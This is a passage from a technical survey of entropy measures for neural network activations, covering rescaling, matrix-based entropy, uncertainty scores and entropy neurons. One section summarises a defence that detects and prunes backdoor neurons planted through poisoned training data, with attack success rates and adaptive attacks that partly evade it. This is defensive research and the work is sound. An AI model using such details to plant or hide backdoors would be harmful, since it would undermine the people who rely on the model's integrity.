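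To measure selectivity for classes, one can average the neuron's activation over each class c, divide by the sum of these averages to get a share q_c, and compute

H_class = −Σ q_c ln q_c

The cat neuron has a class entropy of 0, and the other neuron has ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by the same positive number doesn't change its class entropy, but adding a constant does. If a neuron averages 2 on cats and 1 on each of the other nine classes, its class entropy is 2.27 nats, close to the maximum. Subtracting the baseline of 1 from each average reduces it to 0. Negative averages need adjustment because shares cannot be negative.

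The same formula applies to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to describe each activation vector using a few features from a large set. Feature activations are usually zero or positive, which avoids the problem of negative shares. For both neurons and features, class entropy depends on the chosen classes. A neuron that detects fur would look selective if cats were the only furry animals in the data, and much less selective if the data also included dogs and rabbits. Class entropy also describes only what a neuron responds to, not how much the network relies on that neuron.

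Mostafa and Mondal counted selective neurons more crudely. For each digit in MNIST, a set of handwritten numerals, they selected the 50 neurons in the first layer with the highest average activations. Between the first and last checkpoints, the number of neurons selected for exactly one digit rose from 110 to 156. The number rose for eight of the ten digits and fell slightly for the other two.

### Differential entropy and rescaling

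Differential entropy avoids bins by using a probability density f:

h = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx

For narrow bins of width Δ, the histogram entropy is approximately h − ln Δ, which is why it keeps growing as the bins shrink. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ,

h = ½ ln(2πeσ²)

The differential entropy of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ is 1.42 nats when σ is 1 and −0.88 nats when σ is 0.1. The negative value means that the density is concentrated in a narrow range. Zero differential entropy does not indicate certainty, as zero entropy does for a discrete variable.

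Differential entropy also depends on the unit of measurement. Multiplying every value by a constant *a* adds ln |*a*| to the entropy, so a tenfold increase adds 2.30 nats. This matters for neural networks because their activations can often be rescaled by a large factor without changing the output. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten turns an activation of 2 with an outgoing weight of 3 into an activation of 20 with a weight of 0.3. The neuron still contributes 6 to the next layer and the network computes the same function, but the differential entropy of the values entering the neuron's ReLU rises by 2.30 nats.

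Ranking neurons by their raw differential entropy therefore partly ranks them by an arbitrary scale. Entropies computed from fixed-bin histograms or from a softmax over neurons have the same problem. Applying this rescaling to a whole layer would turn activations of (2, 0, 0, 0) into (20, 0, 0, 0) and reduce their softmax entropy from 0.92 nats to nearly 0. Comparing different inputs to the same fixed model, as Sun and colleagues did, is safer than comparing layers or models.

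Whole layers follow a similar rule. Meni, White and colleagues (2023), in *Entropy-based Guidance of Deep Neural Networks for Accelerated Convergence and Improved Performance*, use the standard result that multiplying a random vector X by an invertible matrix W changes its differential entropy by a known amount:

h(WX) = h(X) + ln |det W|

The determinant, det W, measures how much the matrix expands or shrinks volumes. The formula gives the change in entropy from the weights alone, without estimating the entropy of the data. Meni and colleagues add terms based on this change to the training objective and report that networks learned faster. However, the change can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights and biases of a ReLU layer with 512 neurons and halving the next layer's incoming weights leaves the function unchanged, but adds 512 × ln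 2, or 355 nats, to the first layer's change in entropy.

The output of a typical ReLU neuron has no well-defined differential entropy, even with a fixed scale. If 60% of inputs produce exactly zero, for example, no ordinary density can describe the distribution. One solution is to measure the entropy of the pre-activation, the value just before the ReLU.

### Finding backdoor neurons

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, use differential entropy in a way that removes the scale problem. They study image classifiers with backdoors planted through poisoned training data, meaning that a small share of the training images contains the attacker's trigger. Their method assumes that a neuron's pre-activations over this data follow a mixture of two Gaussian distributions:

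(1 − ρ) N(μ, σ²) + ρ N(μ̂, σ̂²)

Here ρ is the share of poisoned images, μ and σ² are the mean and variance on clean images, and μ̂ and σ̂² are the mean and variance on poisoned ones. The clean and poisoned parts of the distribution almost coincide in an ordinary neuron but lie far apart in a backdoor neuron, so the backdoor neuron's overall distribution is lopsided or has two peaks.

Before computing the entropy, Zheng and colleagues standardise each neuron's values by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so the entropy depends only on the shape of the distribution. A Gaussian has the highest differential entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so a standardised neuron's entropy is at most 1.42 nats, and it is lower if the distribution has two humps.

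Suppose 10% of the images are poisoned, and a backdoor neuron's activations on clean and poisoned images each have a standard deviation of 1, with means 6 apart. The neuron's raw entropy is about 1.74 nats, above an ordinary neuron's 1.42. Its overall standard deviation is 2.06, so standardising subtracts ln 2.06, or 0.72 nats, and leaves 1.02. Without standardisation, a search for low entropy would miss this neuron.

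The defender then prunes (sets to zero) every neuron whose entropy is far below the average for its layer. The default threshold was three standard deviations below that average for CIFAR-10 and four for Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. The table shows how often each attack on a ResNet-18 classifier succeeded on CIFAR-10 before and after pruning, for two different proportions of poisoned images.

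| Attack | Trigger | 10% poisoned: before → after | 1% poisoned: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target label | Small patch | 100% → 0.9% | 99.9% → 0.9% |
| BadNets, each label shifted by one | Small patch | 93.9% → 0.6% | 88.6% → 0.7% |
| Clean-label | Small patch, labels left correct | 98.8% → 0.9% | Attack failed |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 99.7% → 2.8% | 46.8% → 14.2% |
| Blended | Faint overlay | 99.6% → 2.2% | 99.6% → 2.3% |
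| Refool | Reflection | 98.4% → 8.9% | 99.6% → 24.1% |
| Input-aware | Different for each image | 97.9% → 0.9% | 64.0% → 5.2% |

At the 10% level, accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point for every attack. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell by up to 2.3 points. After pruning there, Refool still succeeded 17% of the time, and the other attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. Some backdoors depended on very few neurons. Pruning two neurons brought the single-target BadNets attack below 10% success, while Refool required pruning 79.

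A backdoor neuron is harder to find when less of the data is poisoned, because the second hump in its activation distribution is smaller. In the earlier example, reducing the poisoned share from 10% to 1% raises the standardised entropy from 1.02 to 1.32 nats, much closer to the 1.42 of an ordinary neuron. This fits the weaker results for WaNet, Refool and the input-aware attack, though BadNets and Blended were no harder to remove.

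A backdoor trigger isn't the only thing that can produce the second hump and lower a neuron's standardised entropy. Each class in CIFAR-10 makes up a tenth of the images, so a neuron that responds strongly only to frogs could have the same distribution as one that responds only to a trigger in 10% of the images. Comparing each neuron with its own layer helps if such class-selective neurons are common, because they lower the layer's average and so no longer stand out. Zheng and colleagues found some low-entropy neurons with little influence on the backdoor, but the small loss of accuracy suggests that pruning them did little harm.

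The method's main practical limitation is that the defender needs the poisoned training data. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so they don't produce the second hump. Zheng and colleagues therefore offer an alternative for networks with batch normalisation, which records each neuron's mean and variance during training. The alternative detects the shift that the trigger causes by comparing these records with the mean and variance on a small set of clean images, and it prunes neurons where they differ. This left attack success rates between 0.6% and 7.0% in the seven CIFAR-10 attacks at the 10% level.

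Attackers can try to reduce the shift that a trigger causes in neurons' pre-activations. Zheng and colleagues trained a BadNets backdoor with a penalty on this shift, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time before entropy-based pruning and 9% of the time after it. Training collapsed when they made the penalty stronger. They also tested two existing attacks that disguise triggered images inside the network, which succeeded 3% and 25% of the time after pruning.

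Later work supports the assumption that triggers shift the activations of particular neurons. *PBP* (2024) found that such shifts build up from layer to layer in malware classifiers. *BadActs* (2024) found them in text models and counters them by moving abnormal activations back towards the range for clean text, without removing any neurons.

The entropy method itself has less independent evidence. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes it among 32 defences, and most of the defences it tested did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on smaller datasets. An attacker may also place the backdoor in neurons that process ordinary features, in which case any method that prunes whole neurons can remove the backdoor only by damaging normal predictions.

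## Entropy of a set of activation vectors

Matrix-based entropy measures how evenly a set of activation vectors, such as the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens in a prompt, is spread over different directions. It captures relationships between the vectors that the entropy of a single neuron or layer leaves out.

### From vectors to eigenvalues

The calculation has four steps:

1. Stack the n vectors as the rows of a matrix Z.
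2. Form the Gram matrix K = ZZᵀ, which holds the dot product of every pair of vectors. Its diagonal holds their squared lengths.
3. Divide each eigenvalue of K by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues are never negative, so the resulting shares pᵢ form a probability distribution.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares, S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Identical vectors give an entropy of 0, because K then has only one non-zero eigenvalue. A vector and its opposite also give 0, since they lie on the same line. If n vectors have equal length and are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), K has n equal eigenvalues and the entropy is ln n. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 fall in between. K then has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33 nats.

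Doubling every vector multiplies all the eigenvalues by four and leaves their shares of the total unchanged. Matrix-based entropy therefore doesn't depend on the overall scale of the vectors, as differential entropy does, though it still depends on their relative lengths. Physicists call the same formula von Neumann entropy when they apply it to quantum states.

Step 4 can also use the Rényi formula, whose sum Σ pᵢ^α gives large shares more weight as α grows. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, write the opposite, that smaller eigenvalues contribute more when α is larger, and so does an earlier paper by the same group. The shares of 0.9 and 0.1 show the error:

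| Order α | Smaller share's part of the sum Σ pᵢ^α | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.20 |

As α goes to infinity, the entropy approaches −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue. The misstatement has little effect on the group's results because they normally use α = 1. With α = 2, the entropy can be computed without finding the eigenvalues, because Σ pᵢ² equals the sum of the squared entries of K divided by the square of its trace (the sum of its diagonal).

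*Layer by Layer* also contains a theorem whose inequality seems to be reversed. According to the theorem, the effective rank, which uses the square roots of the eigenvalues instead of the eigenvalues themselves, is never larger than exp(S). But with eigenvalues of 4 and 1, exp(S) is 1.65 and the effective rank is 1.89. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the effective rank is always at least as large as exp(S).

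### What goes into the matrix

The same formula answers different questions depending on which vectors the researcher stacks.

| Vectors in the stack | What high entropy means |
|---|---|
| All the tokens of one prompt | The prompt's tokens have diverse vectors |
| One vector from each of many prompts | The prompts have diverse vectors |
| One vector from each of several answers to one question | The answers differ from one another |

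Only the last of these directly concerns uncertainty. If a prompt lists twenty unrelated words and asks the model to repeat the first one, the token vectors may point in many directions even though the model is almost certain of its next word. With a stack of many prompts, the entropy also depends on which prompts the researcher chose. A thousand questions about chess will probably give a lower entropy than a thousand questions on many different subjects.

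### Prompt entropy and the middle layers

Skean and colleagues call the entropy of one prompt's token vectors "prompt entropy". They used it to study why the middle layers of language models often produce better text embeddings than the last layer. An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text and can be used to classify it or find similar texts. They tested every layer on 32 English embedding tasks. The models included BERT, the text-generating transformers Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, a state-space model that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

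Some middle layer beat the last layer on nearly every task, with average gains between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), reports that picking the best layer raised the average score of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters from 49.8% to 53.3%. Part of such a gain is automatic, because the best of many layers cannot score lower than the last one. The last layer of this model was not the best on 96.6% of tasks, but the model has 24 layers, so the figure would be about 96% if the best layer were random. The clustering of the best layers in the middle is more convincing evidence that middle layers do better.

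On Wikipedia text, Pythia's prompt entropy dipped strongly in the middle layers, while BERT's stayed high throughout and Mamba's was fairly flat. Pythia's dip deepened during training and was greater in larger models. AIM, an image model that predicts the next patch of a picture, showed a similar dip and also performed best in its middle layers, whereas four image models with other training objectives became steadily more accurate towards the last layer. Skean and colleagues conclude that the dip comes from autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next item from the earlier ones.

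They suggest that compressing the text by discarding irrelevant detail makes the middle layers useful. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, layers with lower prompt entropy tended to have higher task scores. But this compares only a couple of dozen layers of one model, and any two quantities that rise or fall towards the middle of the network will correlate. Three other measures, including how little a layer's vectors change when the text contains typing errors, were more strongly related to the scores.

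The 2024 paper also compared prompt entropy with accuracy across the subjects of MMLU. In Llama3-8B, subjects with lower entropy in the middle layers tended to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.43. Mamba2-8B showed no such relationship, which Skean and colleagues attribute to weaker compression. However, Mamba2-8B answered only 26.8% of the questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its accuracy was unlikely to correlate with entropy in any case.

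High-entropy layers can be more useful for other purposes. *Surfing the Activation Wave* tested this in speculative decoding, where a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and a large model checks them. The draft model receives vectors from a few of the large model's layers. With Qwen3-4B, choosing three layers for their high joint entropy increased the number of accepted tokens by 1.6% to 2.2% compared with the usual choice of one early, one middle and one late layer. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the number by 1.0% on average. A low-entropy set performed worst of the three-layer sets on Qwen, but it included the first two layers, so their position may explain the result.

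Unusual text can raise or lower prompt entropy. When Skean and colleagues replaced more and more of a prompt's tokens with copies of a single token, the entropy of Pythia's middle layers fell sharply. Replacing them with random tokens raised the entropy, mostly in the first few layers. Some of the drop follows from the formula, because copies of one token enter the network with the same or nearly the same vector.

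### One very long vector

Prompt entropy can be low even when the tokens' vectors point in very different directions. Each vector contributes to the eigenvalues in proportion to its squared length, so a single long vector can outweigh all the others. Four orthogonal vectors of length 1 have an entropy of 1.39 nats. If one of them has length 100 instead, the eigenvalues are 10,000, 1, 1 and 1, and the entropy is about 0.003 nats.

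The effect is almost as strong in a longer prompt. With 100 orthogonal vectors of length 1, lengthening one to 100 reduces the entropy from 4.61 to 0.10 nats. This also happens when the vectors aren't orthogonal, because the largest eigenvalue of K is at least M², the squared length of the longest vector. If the squared lengths of the others add up to R, the largest share is at least M² / (M² + R), and when that share is close to one, the entropy is close to zero.

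Real language models contain such vectors. The massive activations that often accompany attention sinks make the first token's residual-stream vector far longer than the rest. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys* (2025) connects these activations with the entropy dip that Skean and colleagues found. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the dip, the attention sinks and the extremely long first-token vector appeared together in the middle layers. The paper proves that massive activations necessarily lower the entropy, and its experiments that removed them support a causal link.

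This explanation also fits the finding in *Layer by Layer* that entropy dropped markedly after each addition to the residual stream, while the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps often showed only mild compression. A massive activation stays in the stream after a layer adds it, even if later layers add nothing unusual.

The dip is therefore weak evidence that the middle layers discard irrelevant detail from the text as a whole. One could check this by leaving out the first token or rescaling every vector to length 1 before forming K. In the four-vector example, rescaling restores the entropy to 1.39 nats. The formula in *Layer by Layer* includes neither step.

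Massive activations might also help explain why, in the 2024 paper, the prompt entropies for medical questions formed two separate peaks in the middle layers of transformers. Skean and colleagues found no cause in the prompts' length, difficulty or overlap with the training data. The long vector would produce two such peaks if it appeared for only some prompts, but this explanation is only a guess.

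### Spread across many prompts

Entropy changes differently over depth when the stack contains one vector from each of many prompts. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) took the last token's vector from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The entropy rose strongly in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, then fell in later layers. This does not contradict the dip in prompt entropy, because this measurement compares passages with one another and leaves out their first tokens.

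Schulte and Rügamer subtracted the average vector before computing the entropy. This matters because vectors from unrelated prompts can share a large common component. In Pythia, the average cosine similarity between such vectors was about 0.8. If vectors of equal length have that average similarity, at least 80% of their total squared length lies along one direction. For vectors with 4,096 entries, this limits the entropy to 2.16 nats, when it could otherwise reach 8.32 nats.

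The entropy closely followed estimates of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set. A curved sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it occupies three-dimensional space. Many earlier studies found that estimates of this dimension rise in a network's early layers, and some interpreted the rise as the formation of abstract concepts.

Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot rise in this way. Nearly all the operations in a network are Lipschitz, meaning they cannot stretch distances by more than a fixed factor, and such operations never increase the dimension of a set. Standard attention is Lipschitz only for inputs of limited size. In a language model, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because the possible prompts form a list of separate points. The usual estimators, which compare the distances from each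 point to its nearest neighbours, must therefore be measuring something other than the true dimension.

Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimators reflect how evenly the vectors spread over different directions, as matrix-based entropy does. Entropy can rise from layer to layer without contradicting the theorem. Suppose the vectors vary in two directions, with 0.9 of the variance in the first and 0.1 in the second. A layer that triples the vectors' components in the second direction multiplies the smaller eigenvalue by nine, which makes the two eigenvalues equal. The entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats while the dimension remains two. The evidence connecting the estimators to entropy is that their curves have similar shapes in language and image models. Schulte and Rügamer leave a formal account to later work.

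### Entropy from a binary code

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, estimate the entropy of a set of vectors without using eigenvalues. They train a small network to turn each vector into a string of zeros and ones and then reconstruct the vector from it. The training objective also rewards codes with low entropy and penalises correlations between pairs of bits. If bit i equals one for a fraction xᵢ of the vectors, the entropy estimate in bits is

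H = −Σ [xᵢ log₂ xᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log₂(1 − xᵢ)]

The paper prints only the first term, which would give half a bit for a fair coin flip instead of one bit. This is probably a misprint, because the estimates closely matched the true entropy in a test where it was known. Cho and colleagues built each test vector by flipping a coin for each of r orthogonal vectors and adding up the chosen ones, so the true entropy was r bits. Training the network without the entropy and correlation penalties made the estimates clearly too high. The test was favourable to the method because a binary code can describe these vectors exactly.

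Adding up the entropies of separate bits gives the entropy of the whole code only if the bits are independent, and removing correlations between pairs does not guarantee independence. Suppose two bits are independent fair coin flips, and a third is 1 when the first two differ and 0 when they match. No pair is correlated, and adding their entropies gives 3 bits, but the first two bits determine the third, so the true entropy is 2 bits.

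Cho and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.2-1B, training a separate autoencoder for each combination of layer and token position on vectors from 262,144 texts. Entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, at a higher value in deeper layers. They interpret the levelling-off as a limit on how much information about the text each layer can hold. Entropy could also level off because the autoencoder stops capturing finer differences between the vectors.

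They then gave the model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with different numbers of solved examples before each review. With more examples, accuracy improved and the entropy at the last token fell. Cho and colleagues conclude that examples help the model by removing information irrelevant to the task. The measurement is consistent with this, but it compares vectors from different reviews, so a fall in entropy means that the reviews produced more similar vectors. It does not show that the model became more certain about any one review.

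### EigenScore and disagreement between answers

To measure uncertainty about one question, the stack has to contain several possible answers to it. *INSIDE* (2024) does this with a score called EigenScore. The method samples K answers to the same question and represents each by the residual-stream vector of its last token in a middle layer. It then computes

EigenScore = (1/K) ln det(Σ + εI) = (1/K) Σᵢ ln(λᵢ + ε)

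Here Σ inside the determinant is the K × K matrix of dot products between the answers' vectors, after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own entries. Its eigenvalues are λᵢ. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when an eigenvalue is zero. Up to constants, this log-determinant is the differential entropy of a Gaussian with covariance Σ + εI.

The table compares it with matrix-based entropy for four answers, assuming ε = 0.001 and vectors of length 1. The comparison also assumes that answers with the same meaning have identical vectors and that answers with different meanings have orthogonal ones.

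| Four sampled answers | Eigenvalues | Matrix-based entropy | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −4.83 |
| Three agree, one differs | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.56 | −3.18 |
| Two against two | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.69 | −3.11 |
| All differ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 | 0.00 |

Under these assumptions, matrix-based entropy equals the semantic entropy calculated by counting the answers in each group. Using vectors removes the need for a second model to identify which answers mean the same thing. Partial similarity also affects the entropy, so "Paris" and "Paris, on the Champ de Mars" can be close together without being equivalent.

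EigenScore puts the four cases in the same order but is much more sensitive to small eigenvalues. Suppose all four answers mean the same thing, but differences in wording change the eigenvalues from (4, 0, 0, 0) to (3.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Matrix-based entropy rises only to 0.05 nats, but EigenScore rises from −4.83 to −3.04, which is higher than the score for two identical pairs with different meanings. A larger ε would reduce this sensitivity. EigenScore also depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling them adds 1.39 to the score when all four answers differ, so scores from different models or layers are not directly comparable.

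*INSIDE* tested EigenScore on question answering with LLaMA and OPT models. In most comparisons, it detected wrong answers better than length-normalised entropy and a measure of how many words the sampled answers share. EigenScore still requires several samples, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time receives a low score. To reduce such errors, *INSIDE* also proposes clipping extreme activations while the model generates its answers.

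### FLUE and a bound on output entropy

Gao, Gong and colleagues, in *FLUE* (2025), try to avoid repeated sampling by adding randomness within a single run of the model. Their method has four steps:

1. At each token, select a range of layers whose vectors are similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 for every pair.
2. Blend these vectors using random weights, drawn separately for each entry of the vector.
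3. Repeat the blending several times, pass the results through the model's output layer, and estimate their entropy.
4. Use another model to convert the sequence of token scores into a score for the whole answer.

To justify measuring uncertainty in these vectors, they claim an approximate bound on the entropy of the next token y:

H(y) ≲ H(h) + δ

Here h is the vector at a layer close to the output, and both entropies are averages over plausible settings of the model's weights. For discrete variables, H(y) is at most H(h) + H(y | h), where H(y | h) is the uncertainty about y that remains once h is known. Gao and colleagues assume that H(y | h) is very small near the output because the vector there contains so much information about the prediction.

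The assumption fails where uncertainty matters most. The last layer's vector determines the next token's probabilities, but not which token the model will sample. After "They named the baby", hundreds of names remain possible even if h is known exactly. At the last layer, H(y | h) equals the average token entropy, so it is small only when the model is confident.

A second difficulty is that Gao and colleagues compute H(h) from probability densities, which makes it a differential entropy, and the inequality need not hold for differential entropies. For example, suppose h is a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and y records whether h is positive. Then h determines y, but the differential entropy of h is −3.19 nats, which is less than H(y), 0.69 nats.

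The paper also argues that the random blending approximates Monte Carlo dropout, an established method that runs a network many times with random neurons switched off. The proof covers the limit in which the selected layers' vectors become parallel and the random weights become equal. In that limit every blend is the same, so no randomness is left for estimating uncertainty.

FLUE may still work as a practical score. Gao and colleagues tested it with eight models on five question sets, and the table shows the AUROC averaged over the models.

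| Question set | Length-normalised entropy | Semantic entropy | FLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.761 | 0.767 | 0.808 |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.775 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 0.693 | 0.754 | 0.800 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 0.611 | 0.867 | 0.807 |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 0.611 | 0.869 | 0.770 |

FLUE beat semantic entropy in 22 of the 40 combinations of model and question set, without sampling several answers. Some of its performance may come from the learned conversion in step 4, which semantic entropy does not have. FLUE was also unreliable across models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the newest of the eight, it did worse than semantic entropy on all five question sets, with an average AUROC of 0.64 compared with 0.81.

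## Neurons that set the output entropy and hidden states that encode it

A few neurons in the last layer of a language model, called entropy neurons, change how spread out the output distribution is while hardly changing which token is most likely. Earlier work on GPT-2 found and named them but did not explain how they worked. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identified the mechanism.

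### How an entropy neuron works

A neuron in the last feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector, its output weights, to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. For most neurons, this raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights, but the unembedding matrix converts almost none of what they add into logits. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that did nothing useful should have shrunk. Stolfo and colleagues inferred that these neurons act in some other way, and they traced it to the final normalisation:

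1. The neuron adds a long vector in a direction that hardly affects the logits.
2. The residual stream gets longer.
3. The final normalisation divides the whole stream by its new, larger size.
4. The parts of the stream that do affect the logits are now smaller, so all the logits shrink by the same factor and the softmax spreads out.

Suppose the residual stream has four numbers, and the model normalises them by dividing by their root mean square, as Llama models do. The logits of three tokens are three times the first, second and third normalised numbers, respectively. The fourth number affects the logits only through normalisation. An entropy neuron adds 15 to the fourth number, which doubles the length of the residual stream vector.

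| | Residual stream | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron off | (7, 5, 1, 0) | 4.85, 3.46, 0.69 | 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Neuron on | (7, 5, 1, 15) | 2.42, 1.73, 0.35 | 0.62, 0.31, 0.08 | 0.86 |

The logits halve, the entropy rises by about half, and the tokens stay in the same order. Doubling the sampling temperature would have the same effect, but an entropy neuron can change the spread by a different amount at each token. GPT-2's normalisation also adds a learned constant after the division. The constant does not shrink with the rest, so the order can change slightly in such models.

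### Directions that hardly affect the logits

The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix's input space into 768 perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly moving in that direction changes the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that these values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions with almost no effect on the logits. They call these directions the effective null space.

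The six entropy neurons they studied in GPT-2 Small write almost exclusively into it. The measure they use is the fraction of a neuron's output vector w that lies in the null space:

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖ / ‖w‖

The columns of V₀ are the null-space directions, which make up 12 of the 768 directions. A vector in a random direction would have a ρ of about 0.13, and one lying entirely in the null space would have a ρ of 1.

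Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, may be one reason models end up with directions they cannot use to choose tokens. Stolfo and colleagues compared two 160-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The model trained with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest. They suggest that dropout encourages a model to store information redundantly, which leaves some directions unused.

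### Total and direct effects

To test whether entropy neurons work through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues used mean ablation, which fixes a neuron's activation at its average over many texts. They measured how much this changed the model's loss, the surprise of the token that actually came next. The total effect is the average size of the change when the rest of the model runs normally. To measure the direct effect, they held the normalisation's divisor at its value before the ablation, so the loss could change only through the neuron's own contribution to the logits.

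On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small did not differ significantly, but those of the six entropy neurons differed substantially. For some of these six, the direct effect was a small fraction of the total.

The share of the effect that goes through normalisation is one minus the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect. If ablation changes the loss by 0.010 normally and by 0.002 with the divisor held fixed, the share is 80%. It was about that high for entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, so the null-space mechanism accounts for most of the effect in only some models. Stolfo and colleagues also found that ablating these neurons in LLaMA2 7B changed the entropy but had little effect on the model's top token.

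The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to act as a hedge against confident errors. Capping its activation at its average slightly reduced the loss when the model's prediction was right, but increased it when the model was confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", but a different token followed. The neuron's activity reduced the resulting spike in loss.

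The toy example shows why this trade can be worthwhile. Turning the neuron on raises the surprise from 0.24 to 0.49 nats in the common case where the first token is correct, but lowers it from 4.39 to 2.56 nats in the rare case where the third is correct.

### Repeated text

Text that repeats an earlier passage is easy to predict because the model can copy what came next the first time. Attention heads called induction heads do this by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and reading the token after it. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages of web text, each repeated once. Loss and entropy fell during the second copy, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

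They then capped individual neurons at their average activation in the first copy. For the strongest neuron, this cut the output entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. Repetition had already lowered the entropy, so even a 70% cut may be a modest drop in nats. For two other neurons, the same intervention slightly raised the entropy. In ordinary web text containing a repeated phrase of six tokens, removing the strongest neuron's effect reduced entropy by up to 20%.

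Stolfo and colleagues also tested whether induction heads drive the neuron by forcing selected heads to attend only to the first token of the text, the usual attention sink. Doing this to one induction head considerably reduced the neuron's activation, and doing it to three brought it close to its level in the first copy. The neuron therefore responds to something earlier layers compute about the text. Lower confidence makes sense here because the repetition can stop at any point. After "Mr. Smith" has appeared once, a second "Mr." may introduce someone else.

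### Token frequency neurons

When the context gives a model little information about the next token, the overall frequency of each token is a reasonable guide. Stolfo and colleagues found that the output of Pythia 410M moves closer to these frequencies as its entropy rises. They also found "token frequency neurons" that control this. Each one changes every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency. It acts on the logits directly, without needing the normalisation, and can change how the tokens rank.

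In Pythia 410M, the clearest example of a neuron that moves the output towards the token frequencies suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, the reverse of what one might expect. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies.

Suppose three tokens make up 70%, 20% and 10% of all text, but the model gives them probabilities of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Subtracting the logarithm of each token's frequency from its logit changes the probabilities to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, which match the frequencies, and raises the entropy from 0.35 to 0.80 nats.

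Stolfo and colleagues identified these neurons by ablating each neuron in the last layer with and without letting the logits change along the frequency direction. They found token frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B as well. But in GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons had a much larger effect on the distance between the output and the token frequencies.

### Evidence from later studies

If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor in the final normalisation, they should stop working in a model where that divisor is fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced each normalisation divisor with a constant, one at a time, and trained the model further to recover from each change.

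Ablating any of the top three entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version with fixed divisors. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, though further training with normalisation intact also weakened the neurons.

The modified model was also overconfident. Its average output entropy was 2.53 nats, compared with 2.86 in the original, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the original model's error as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons only partly explains this, because removing normalisation also changes the inputs to every attention and feed-forward step.

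The evidence from newer models is more mixed. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for last-layer neurons that write into the null space and affect all logits about equally, and found some in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, however, these neurons had smaller output weights than other neurons, so entropy neurons don't always have large output weights.

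Tighidet and colleagues tested these neurons with prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They recorded whether the model copied the false statement, gave the answer it had learned, or gave another answer. Ablating the entropy neurons changed the type of answer in only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts, but in every model this was more than ablating at least 90% of random sets of neurons did. In four of the five models, ablation turned 2% to 6% of the other answers into copies of the false statement, but there was no such shift in Mistral.

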